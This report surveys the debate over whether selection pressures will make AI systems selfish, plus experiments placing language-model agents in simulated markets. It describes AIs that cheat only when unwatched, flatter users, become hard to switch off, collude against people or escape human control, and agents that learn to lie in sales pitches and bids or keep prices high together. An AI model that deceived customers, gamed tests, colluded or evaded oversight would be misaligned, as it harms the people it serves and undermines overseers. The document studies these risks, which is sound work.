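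AI developers already have to choose between safety and competitiveness. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding which safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This commitment is still weaker than one that applies regardless of what competitors do.

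Economic theory gives some reason to expect more changes like this one. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which firms see enormous value in building AGI first, though unsafe systems might cause a catastrophe. The model implies that intense competition can make the race riskier.

OpenAI's change shows that a leading developer is willing to make its standards depend on what its competitors do, but not that OpenAI has lowered any safeguard because of a competitor or would have lost customers by keeping the old rule.

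A single case also can't show how often developers make such changes. Better evidence would come from following many developers for years, to see whether those that pay for safety lose customers, investors or staff to those that don't.

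## Whether natural selection will shape AI systems, 2023 to 2026

When a company replaces one AI system with another, or a developer bases a new model on an old one, some designs spread and others disappear. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety regards this as natural selection and predicts it will favour AIs that act against human interests. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think it is more like dog breeding, in which people decide which animals have offspring and can choose gentle ones. In 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher addressed the dispute in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

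### Selection for selfishness

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI will easily meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Armies, companies and hobbyists want different things from AI, so there will be many kinds (variation). Developers build new systems from old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and methods that worked before (heredity). Some systems win more users and imitators than others (differential reproduction). Web browsers have already changed this way. People abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer for browsers such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft moved to a new browser, Edge, that uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

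Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others. A selfish AI need not intend harm, just as a cuckoo doesn't when it lays its eggs in another bird's nest. The definition is broad enough to include an AI that does a job well and leaves a person unemployed, and AIs that help one another but not people.

Hendrycks expects selection to favour such behaviour because an AI with scruples has fewer options. Suppose one company instructs its AI never to break the law, and a competitor instructs its AI not to get caught. The competitor's AI may obey the law almost all the time, but it earns more on the few occasions when it can profit from a crime without being detected. Other traits could also help an AI spread. It can seem more useful than it is by telling people what they want to hear. If it runs half of a firm's operations, the firm will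 find it hard to switch off. And if it gains money and influence, it can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to buy more copies.

Competition could push people to accept these AIs even if they saw the danger. Hendrycks imagines military leaders who are sure they will lose a war unless they give their AIs more autonomy, and who believe that doing so carries a 10% chance of losing control of them. Leaders who think their country's survival is at stake might well accept that risk.

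Most of this concerns what AIs might do to people, but Hendrycks also predicts a general erosion of values. If AIs can edit their own code, some may come to value their own spread above everything else, and those AIs will outcompete any that still care about beauty, pleasure or friendship. Hendrycks calls this "fitness convergence". The patience reply applies here too, because an AI that valued beauty could put growth first for a while and enjoy beauty later.

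Hendrycks argues that competition has already eroded safety, and he compares today's AI with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue followed rules that its engineers could inspect. Neural networks learn for themselves, and developers often can't explain what the networks have learned or predict what they will be able to do. Developers accepted this because the networks perform better. The history is accurate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of competition. A single developer without competitors would probably have switched to neural networks too, because the older methods could do much less.

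### Why kindness might not extend to people

Natural selection has also produced a lot of altruism, so Hendrycks asks whether the same mechanisms would protect people from AIs.

One of them is kinship. Animals often help their relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out, a gene for helping relatives spreads if

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative and r is how closely related they are. For full siblings r is a half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. For an AI and its exact copy, r would be 1. Hendrycks thinks humans and AIs are far too different for kinship to favour kindness between them, so it would only make AIs favour one another.

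Reciprocity works while each side can return the other's favours. People rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them, and Hendrycks expects people to have little to offer far more capable AIs. That may not rule out cooperation, because in Hall's example of the widget maker, a very productive worker still gains by trading with a slow neighbour. But the land and energy that keep the neighbour alive might produce more in another use than the worker gains from the trade.

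Selection between groups can favour cooperation within each group. But once people contribute nothing, a group of AIs that includes people will lose to a group that doesn't.

Hendrycks points out that relying on very intelligent AIs to work out that harming people is wrong, and to behave accordingly, requires three things to be true: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AIs will act on them. Even if each were 80% likely and they were independent, the chance that all three hold would be only about 51%.

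These arguments apply to AIs that no longer need people. AIs now spread largely because they help people, and much of the dispute is about how long that will last.

### Remedies that selection might wear down

Hendrycks discusses several remedies and thinks all of them have gaps. Developers can reward AIs for good behaviour during training, but in practice they reward whatever looks good to them. Hendrycks describes a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for pulling a drowning child out of the Seine and later began pushing children in. Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted more at other times.

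Even an honest AI could do great damage by pursuing one moral theory to an extreme. Hendrycks therefore suggests a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for several theories and follows the compromise they reach. Delegates who object to killing might block a proposal to replace humans with happier machines. This should make extreme outcomes less likely, although an AI could still pretend to follow the parliament.

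Developers could also give an AI an artificial conscience that blocks unacceptable actions, or use tools that inspect its plans. Self-deception would be a problem for some of these checks, because an AI that wrongly believed its plan was safe would pass a test of honesty.

Another of Hendrycks's remedies resembles Brin's hope that AIs would keep one another honest. In an "AI Leviathan", AIs and people would cooperate to stop any single AI from seizing power. This arrangement would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, or if the AIs colluded against people. To prevent collusion, people would have to remain valuable to the AIs, perhaps because developers had built them to need human wellbeing to function properly. But AIs without this need would be more efficient, so selection would tend to remove the need.

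Hendrycks also recommends regulation, more safety research and withholding rights from AIs for several decades. Above all, he wants companies and countries to cooperate to reduce competition. He hopes that several imperfect measures will protect people better than any one of them. If three independent safeguards each missed 20% of dangerous AIs, only 0.8% would get past all three. But safeguards that share a weakness offer much less protection, because an AI that can fool one may be able to fool the others.

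### Breeders and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They reply that these are minimal and that processes with very different results can meet them.

They use an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Instead of asking whether a process counts as natural selection, Godfrey-Smith grades it on several scales, some of which concern how accurately offspring resemble their parents and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Boudry and Friederich think AI development differs from a textbook case in several ways:

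| | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often large changes that engineers plan |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many systems, including competitors' |
| Selection | Blind | By people with aims and some foresight |

They think the difference in selection matters most. Dog breeders have often killed dogs that bit people, or kept them from having puppies. Many breeds became gentle and obedient as a result, even though dogs met all of Lewontin's conditions throughout.

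Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard, AI is still domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to develop a successor to GPT-4, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and reproduced. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI for the same purpose.

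Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. His argument that AI will evolve uses a definition so broad that it covers dog breeding, but his argument that AIs will become selfish requires selection to be blind.

Hendrycks had anticipated part of this objection. In an appendix, he argues that the distinction between natural and artificial selection isn't useful here, because competition limits what people can choose. A developer who must pick the most competitive AI to stay in business does what natural selection would have done.

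Boudry and Friederich are right that the conclusion doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions alone. But deliberate choices don't guarantee an outcome that anybody wants. In the earlier example of the uploaded lawyers, Ben replaced Ann because he was content with less, even though both made every copy on purpose. The outcome depends on whether the people who choose an AI notice a harmful trait and have a reason to reject it. A firm will reject an AI that steals from it but may keep one that cheats its competitors.

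The same difficulty affects their view of the more distant future. They doubt that superintelligent AIs would submit to blind evolution when they could plan their own improvements. A single superintelligence could probably avoid it, but many competing ones might each plan carefully and still harm themselves collectively, like the fish farmers who polluted their lake.

### AIs that hide what they want

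An intelligent AI might work out how people select AIs and hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI would try this. But such an AI is selfish already, so its deception can't explain how it became selfish. If natural selection were the cause, AIs would have to become slightly more selfish and deceptive over many generations, without their developers ever noticing and responding effectively. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this. A sudden failure of training could also produce a deceptive AI, perhaps with catastrophic results, but natural selection would not be the cause.

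This is a good reply to the claim that selection would create selfishness from nothing. But selection can spread a trait that arose in some other way, and tests can help it do so. Suppose developers have 1,000 versions of an AI, of which 100 cheat openly and ten cheat only when nobody is watching. A test removes 95 of the open cheats but only one of the hidden ones. This cuts the number of cheats from 110 to 14 and makes the AIs much safer on average, but nine of the remaining 14 are hidden cheats, compared with ten of the original 110. If developers base their next generation on the survivors, most of the remaining cheating will be hidden.

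### Planes, reactors and harm to other people

Competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete hard for passengers and have become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, though some early critics expected operators to cut corners on safety.

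Hendrycks also mentions aviation, but to argue for regulation. He notes that deaths on US commercial flights fell by 95% in 20 years, and warns that aviation's rules often came only after people had died. Boudry and Friederich also partly credit regulation and liability laws. Their examples therefore show that safety can improve under competition, but not that competition alone improves it.

Boudry and Friederich consider two ways AI might be harder to control. Regulators can study the main ways a reactor might fail, but AI has so many uses that they can't list every danger in advance. Engineers also understand planes and reactors far better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich answer that people bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes. There were accidents, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous, but the breeders' choices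 weren't blind in the sense that favours selfishness.

Who suffers the harm matters more for value erosion. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers and is widely reported. Airlines' total carbon emissions, which do passengers no immediate harm, rose for decades while crashes became rarer. If AIs gradually pushed out leisure or kindness, there might never be an accident to investigate, and the firms using those AIs might do very well.

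### If AIs escape human control

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations could well evolve a drive to survive and dominate. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an extreme version, a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners use it to print their offspring. Boudry and Friederich think AIs could also become feral by accident or because someone released them on purpose.

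Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in PNAS in 2026 that AI was moving closer to evolving by natural selection. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist known for work on the major transitions in evolution. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry notes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that they think evolvable AI could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence, much as viruses do great harm without any intelligence.

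In Tierra, an early experiment in digital evolution, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites that exploited other programs evolved without anyone designing them, though the experiment ran safely inside a closed system.

AI might evolve much faster than living things. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute involved in the work, says that evolvable AI could pass on abilities it had acquired and improve itself by design, instead of relying on chance mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics by taking in genes from other bacteria. An AI could look for code that would help it survive and add it to its own.

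Boudry and Friederich treated borrowing and planned changes as signs that AI development isn't very Darwinian, while Müller and colleagues see them as reasons to worry. Both can be right, because borrowing blurs the lines of descent but can also spread a harmful trait very quickly.

### Domesticated, not feral

Boudry answers the warning in detail in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a shorter version of which appeared in PNAS as *Domesticated, not feral*. He accepts the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but thinks breeders still firmly control today's AI.

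His main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that Müller and colleagues regard as a step towards an ecosystem. It picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version and tests the result on programming tasks. Successful agents become the parents of later ones. Boudry points out that humans still decide what counts as success, because they chose the tests.

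Müller and colleagues reply that breeding AI is riskier than breeding livestock, because a more intelligent AI may be harder to control, whereas a cow that gives more milk is not. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which play far better than the best humans and still do what people tell them. This shows that greater ability needn't bring a wish to dominate. It is less reassuring about general-purpose agents that can write software and spend money, because a chess program that went wrong could affect only its games.

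Control over AI is also spread among many people. Anyone can modify a model once its developer has published it, and some people will select for addictiveness or the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that crop breeding was once spread among thousands of farmers too, and that the varied tastes of the people selecting AIs make it less likely that all AIs will evolve in the same direction. This is convincing where tastes vary, but less so for firms, which may use AI for very different tasks but all need to make a profit.

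Boudry compares addictive AIs to cigarettes, which do harm because tobacco companies want to make money, not because of blind evolution. The comparison is apt, but it supports his opponents' case as much as his own. If competition leads firms to breed AIs that weaken people's friendships or patience, those values erode even though every AI remains fully domesticated.

### Living with feral AI

Boudry expects someone to release self-copying AIs eventually, and agrees that it would be hard to get rid of them all. Any imperfect attempt to destroy them would favour the ones best able to resist it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he doesn't expect them to defeat humanity. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have been in an arms race for decades without a truly catastrophic result. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and domesticated AIs could help hunt down feral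 ones.

A reader added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are friendlier than wolves, so escaped AIs might keep some of their docility. Biological evidence gives this limited support. According to the review *Getting Back to Nature*, domestication can leave animals and plants less able to thrive in the wild, yet feral populations establish themselves anyway. Inherited friendliness might also fade over generations if it no longer helped.

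Parasites may be the wrong comparison for an AI that could run its own power stations and factories, because a parasite usually suffers if its host dies out, while a competitor gains if its rival does. Boudry himself mentions the large mammals that human hunters drove to extinction. He thinks feral AIs would be different because they would face capable domesticated AIs. This seems reasonable as long as the domesticated AIs remain stronger.

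### What breeders can't see

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even breeding could go badly wrong. As AIs become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour rather than their inner workings, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, which could open the way to an ecosystem.

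Suppose an AI fails disastrously once in a million tasks. If developers test it on 100,000 tasks, they have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If its copies then carry out a billion tasks, they will cause about 1,000 disasters on average.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders judged their animals by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years. That is true, but a dog with a rare flaw can bite only a few people. Developers can run the same flawed AI in millions of places at once, so the breeders' success is weak evidence that testing behaviour will be enough for AI.

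Boudry also thinks that when today's language models lie, they only imitate the deceptive people in their training data. An animal that deceives well can spread its genes, but a language model gains nothing similar from fooling a user. Imitation may explain why a model lies in a particular conversation. But if customers prefer models that flatter and mislead them, developers have a reason to copy those models, and deceptiveness would then affect which ones spread.

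Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious damage. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Both sides nevertheless support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

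### When to call an AI evolvable

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to enforce unless regulators can tell when a system is moving from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
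- whether it can change them, for example by rewriting or merging them
- whether rewards, sales, survival or something else favours some versions over others
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through web browsers, cloud computers or robots

They want developers of powerful agents to record which earlier versions each new version came from. They also want developers to have to meet fixed conditions before releasing an agent, such as ensuring that it can't rent cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision.

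This is more useful than a general warning because inspectors could check most of it. But Rana and Singh mainly list prohibitions and don't say how much copying, change or selection makes a system dangerous. A useful agent might well have all five properties to some degree.

### Servants instead of rivals

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel goes further than Boudry and Friederich and expects selection to make AI servile. Animals compete and dominate because their ancestors had to survive on their own, while people keep a technology because it is useful to them. An AI selected for usefulness should therefore try to please its users. Heylighen warns that this has its own dangers. Some people have become psychotic or killed themselves after chatbots encouraged their delusions or despair.

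Heylighen adds that language models have no drive to keep themselves going and do nothing between prompts. This describes a chatbot better than an agent that works towards a goal for days. A reader of Boudry's essay made a similar point, predicting that agents would soon have fairly stable goals over long periods.

Even if Heylighen is right, servile AIs wouldn't necessarily protect human values. An AI that does whatever its owner wants will compete ruthlessly if its owner wants growth above all else. Heylighen is mainly replying to fears that AIs will seize power for themselves, but human values could erode even if they don't.

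### Evidence that could decide between them

Everyone in this debate thinks blind selection among self-copying AIs would be dangerous. They disagree about AIs whose reproduction people still control. Hendrycks expects competition to spread harmful traits among them anyway, while Boudry and Friederich expect customers, developers and regulators to limit those traits.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites in support of his argument, suggests what to measure. It divides the change in a trait from one generation to the next into two parts:

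change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z measures the trait in each AI, w is the number of copies that AI leaves, and w̄ is the average number of copies. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between copies and trait, which is positive if AIs with more of the trait leave more copies. Δz is how far the copies differ from the original in that trait, and E means the average over all AIs. The Cov term therefore measures selection, and the E term measures changes between versions, including those developers make on purpose.

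Suppose 20% of AIs break rules when nobody is watching, and each of these leaves 10% more copies than an honest AI. Selection alone would raise their share to about 21.6%. If developers also retrain a tenth of the rule-breaking copies to be honest, the share falls to about 19.4%. Retraining about 7% of those copies would keep it at 20%.

Hendrycks's case would be much stronger if hidden rule-breaking became more common over several generations of widely used AIs despite developers' efforts to remove it, especially where competition was fiercest. A steady decline in hidden rule-breaking under the same conditions would favour Boudry and Friederich. A rise in flattery wouldn't settle the matter, because both Heylighen and Hendrycks predict it.

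Boudry cites a report that newer models score better on alignment tests, which suggests that domestication is working. But developers can train their models to do well on tests they know about, so measuring this would require tests the developers haven't seen. Following several generations of real products would also take years, so experiments in small artificial markets, the subject of the next section, are useful.

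## Experiments on AI agents under market selection, 2024 to 2026

Researchers have begun to put AI agents into small artificial markets and record how their behaviour changes. In the experiment that best meets Lewontin's conditions, agents that lost money went bankrupt, and altered copies of profitable agents took their place. In other experiments, agents changed through training or by rewriting their own instructions. These changes can also do harm, but they are not natural selection among agents.

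### Twenty agents doing arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, created populations of 20 agents that all ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The agents had no calculator, and the model's extended reasoning mode was off, so they could work through the steps only by writing them out.

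Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. The two markets differed in what they charged for:

- In the accuracy market, each wrong answer cost 500 units. Agents could write as much as they liked for free.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token they wrote. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

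An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. In the accuracy market, a new agent went bankrupt on its third wrong answer in a row. To replace a bankrupt agent, the researchers' program chose one of the five most profitable survivors at random and asked Claude to rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

The researchers also ran a version without selection, to see what the rewriting did by itself. It had no payments, and each round the program replaced two randomly chosen agents with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each version ten times, with these average results:

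| | Correct answers, round 1 | Correct answers, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The surviving prompts fit these results. Those in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", and those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator".

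The changes without selection were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Still, a rise from 38% to 67% is large, and ten runs may be too few to confirm it. Claude may tend to ask for more care whenever it rewrites a prompt, so it is safer to compare each market with the final round of the runs without selection. By that measure, selection added about 27 percentage points in the accuracy market, roughly half of the total rise, and removed 57 points in the token market. The evidence that selection did harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped.

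Selection in the token market was harsh. The average agent lost about 209 units in the first round, a rate that would bankrupt it in the fifth. By the final round, all the agents in eight of the ten runs descended from one of the 20 founders, much as copies of Ben took over the legal profession in the earlier example. The average agent was still spending 160 units to earn 100, so more rounds might have shortened the answers further.

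### Correlated traits

The token market charged only for length, yet accuracy collapsed. Pilgrim and colleagues explain this through correlated traits, which change together under selection because they have a common basis. Here, the model multiplies large numbers correctly more often when it writes out its working. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was still 0.78 without selection, so the link comes from the model, not the markets.

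Suppose that half the agents in a token market write out their working, use 400 tokens and get 80% of answers right. The other half answer at once, use 50 tokens and get 5% right. The careful agents lose 300 units a round and go bankrupt in the fourth round, while the hasty ones gain 50 a round. Copies of the hasty agents replace the careful ones, and average accuracy falls from 42.5% to about 5%. The number of copies depends only on answer length, but longer answers are more accurate, so the covariance between copies and accuracy in the Price equation is negative.

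Animal breeders who deliberately select for one trait can also get another that they didn't choose. Chickens bred for fast growth, for example, often have weak legs.

Pilgrim and colleagues picked the task because they knew about the link between length and accuracy. Other links are harder to predict. Their paper cites earlier research in which models trained to write insecure code also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. A firm that chooses its agents by price may therefore also be selecting for traits it doesn't know about.

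### Agents that knew nothing about the market

The agents had no information about how the market paid them, their risk of bankruptcy or whether their answers were correct, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote their prompts wasn't given the rules either. The change was in which prompts survived. No agent could have decided to cut corners to save money, so a test for bad motives would have found none.

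This rules out the explanation that intelligent agents understood the incentives and exploited them, which is hard to exclude in many other experiments. It also means that testing agents one at a time for harmful aims isn't enough. Developers would have to track the whole population and know which behaviors the market rewards.

The experiment doesn't settle whether AI development is more like blind selection or dog breeding, because the researchers set the rules and then let the market run. A developer who looked at the answers would soon notice that 90% of them were wrong.

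### When customers can check

The token market paid agents for wrong answers, but accuracy rose when errors were expensive. Few real customers would keep paying for arithmetic that is nearly always wrong, so the experiment shows the loss of a quality that nobody paid for, not that competition destroys qualities that customers want and can check.

The figures from Pilgrim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what would happen in a market that charged for both errors and tokens, which they didn't test. The average agent at the end of one market was careful, using 443 tokens per answer and getting 6% of its answers wrong. The average agent at the end of the other was hasty, using 160 tokens and getting 90% wrong. The careful agent uses 283 more tokens per answer and makes 0.84 fewer errors, so at one unit per token it does better if an error costs more than 283 ÷ 0.84, or about 337 units.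 With a fine of 500, customers would have to catch about two thirds of all errors to give careful agents the advantage. Occasional checks might not be enough unless the fine were much larger.

Customers can easily check arithmetic, but they have a harder time judging legal advice or a summary of a long report, and some people harmed by bad work aren't customers at all. The result from the token market is more relevant in these cases.

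### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied audiences that judge a text without being able to check it. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. The harm in their experiment came from this training, which changed the models.

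The model wrote two texts about each product, candidate or story. Twenty simulated people with different life stories, all played by GPT-4o mini, gave their thoughts on the texts and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to produce texts like the one the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought. GPT-4o then looked for misleading or harmful content in the model's texts about 1,024 products, candidates or stories that hadn't appeared in training.

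The abstract's headline figures partly combine results from different models and training methods, so the following table pairs the results for each model trained with text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and problem | Model | Win rate | Texts with the problem, before | Texts with the problem, after |
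|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Most of the problems became more common, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts but fell in Llama's. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any extra sales. Some of the numbers are small. For example, the count of misleading pitches from Qwen rose from about nine to 13.

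El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age, income and education instead of life stories. Misrepresentation and populist language increased again, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training a model to be popular can therefore make it less honest, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the audience.

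Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 56% of 925 comparisons. But they only read the descriptions. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the original description didn't mention silicone. Someone who bought the case could find out what it was made of, return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise made-up claims in this way.

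### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the agents changed through self-revision. Two agents bid for a contract, and a client played by GPT-4o chose between them. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can meet the budget but needs 21 days. The other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. The client can't see these limits, so either bidder can improve its chances by misstating them.

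After a round of bidding, an agent learned whether it had won, read the client's feedback and rewrote its strategy. When GPT-5 did this without any instruction about honesty, its win rate rose from 6% to 48%. The share of its statements that contained a false claim rose from 64% to 78%, and this share also rose for the other five models.

The agents were dishonest even before they revised anything, with every model making at least one false claim in 84% or more of its sessions. Revision made this worse. The size of the increase in win rates is also hard to interpret, because in the contests that supply the "before" figures, the two bidders' win rates add up to far less than 100%, although the client is instructed to pick one of them.

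Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, rivals using a different strategy can't displace it. Their experiment can't establish this, because only one of the two bidders revised its strategy, and it did so only once. If both revised, they couldn't both win more often, and they might end up lying more without gaining any advantage.

The bidders also had no reputation to lose. A real client would notice on day 15 that the website wasn't ready and could warn others.

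### Whether complaints keep sellers honest

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, added a reputation system. AI merchants wrote product listings and could invent features. The platform couldn't check the claims, but buyers who felt misled could complain, which lowered the merchant's rating and sales.

Instructing merchants to be honest had little effect. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features they added were still false. AI buyers preferred a listing with one invented feature to an honest one at least 80% of the time.

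Losing sales barely changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when the researchers followed each fall in rating with a note to reconsider what they had been doing. Given this note and a memory of past penalties, the two models that had invented the most features reduced the share of their added features that were false by about 60 percentage points.

Selection might succeed where the penalty alone failed. Yang and colleagues kept the same merchants in business throughout, so a merchant that didn't learn from lost sales could go on lying. In a market with bankruptcies, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues built, dishonest merchants could disappear even if they learned nothing from lost sales. This would work only if complaints cost them more than their lies earned, which depends on how many buyers discover the truth.

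### Sellers that compete less

Competition can also fail when sellers collude tacitly, keeping prices high without an explicit agreement and earning more at their customers' expense. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested whether better prompts would encourage this. Two GPT-5.2 agents set prices in four simulated markets for 30 periods each. A separate model then read the records and rewrote a set of general advice that both sellers received, and the process repeated three times. The sellers didn't revise the advice themselves, and neither went out of business.

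The sellers already charged more than the competitive price before receiving any advice. Revision didn't significantly raise their total profits, but it made prices steadier and brought each seller's profit closer to what it would earn under a monopoly (p = 0.03). The advice was to keep a stable discount relative to the rival, avoid identical prices and raise prices when the rival's drifted upwards. It also worked in four new markets.

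Rival firms wouldn't normally share a strategist, though they might buy pricing software from the same supplier. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also have a large effect on prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a prompt that stressed long-run profit led to much higher prices than one that pointed out the benefits of undercutting rivals. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction not to collude lowered prices almost to the cost of production.

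Agents can learn to cooperate against outsiders without any secret messages, which weakens the hope that many AGIs would keep one another in check. Omohundro wanted a social contract to withstand this, among other dangers. But collusion also relaxes the pressure that drives value erosion, because sellers with comfortable profits can afford things that don't pay for themselves.

### From accuracy to moral values

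Accuracy is a useful quality, but the objection is about things like kindness, leisure and play. The token market suggests that an agent will lose such a quality if keeping it is expensive and nobody pays for it. Kindness to strangers may be more likely to be lost than accuracy, since the stranger who benefits usually isn't the customer. But nobody knows how kindness correlates with the traits that markets pay for. If the training that makes a model helpful to customers also makes it considerate towards everyone else, selection for helpfulness could preserve both.

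*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) found that the underlying model affected how cooperation changed over ten generations of a donation game. Cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to moral values. Three language models, instructed to be either selfish or concerned for the group, wrote strategies for simple games. Then 512 simulated users each chose a model and an attitude. In each generation, every user compared earnings with another user picked at random, and was more likely to copy that user's choice if that user had earned more. Successful combinations of model and attitude therefore spread through the population, which makes this a form of selection.

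In one game, each player can keep a unit of money or contribute it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the group. A player who contributes gets back half of that unit in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64, although the group as a whole still gains.

| Game | Users with group-minded agents, groups of 4 | Users with group-minded agents, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
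| Contributing to a shared fund | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% |
| Sharing a limited resource | 56% | 19% |

Selfish agents dominated all three games in groups of 64, and everyone ended up much poorer than they could have been. Cooperation survived better in small groups, probably because some of them were all cooperators and did very well. If half of all users have group-minded agents, about one in 16 random groups of four will be all cooperators, but a group of 64 almost never will be.

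This is fairly good evidence that selection can erode concern for others when that concern puts an agent at a disadvantage. But the researchers used games that reward selfishness, so they assumed premise 2 of the objection and didn't test it. The agents were also anonymous and couldn't use methods that help people cooperate, such as talking, building a reputation or punishing cheats. None of these experiments gave agents anything like leisure or play, so they don't show whether selection would erode those too.

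Selection in these experiments also acted on the agents' instructions, while the underlying models stayed the same. The owner of a hasty agent in the token market could restore its accuracy at once by giving it a careful agent's prompt. But the agent would then use 443 tokens per answer, lose 343 units a round, and go bankrupt in the third round.

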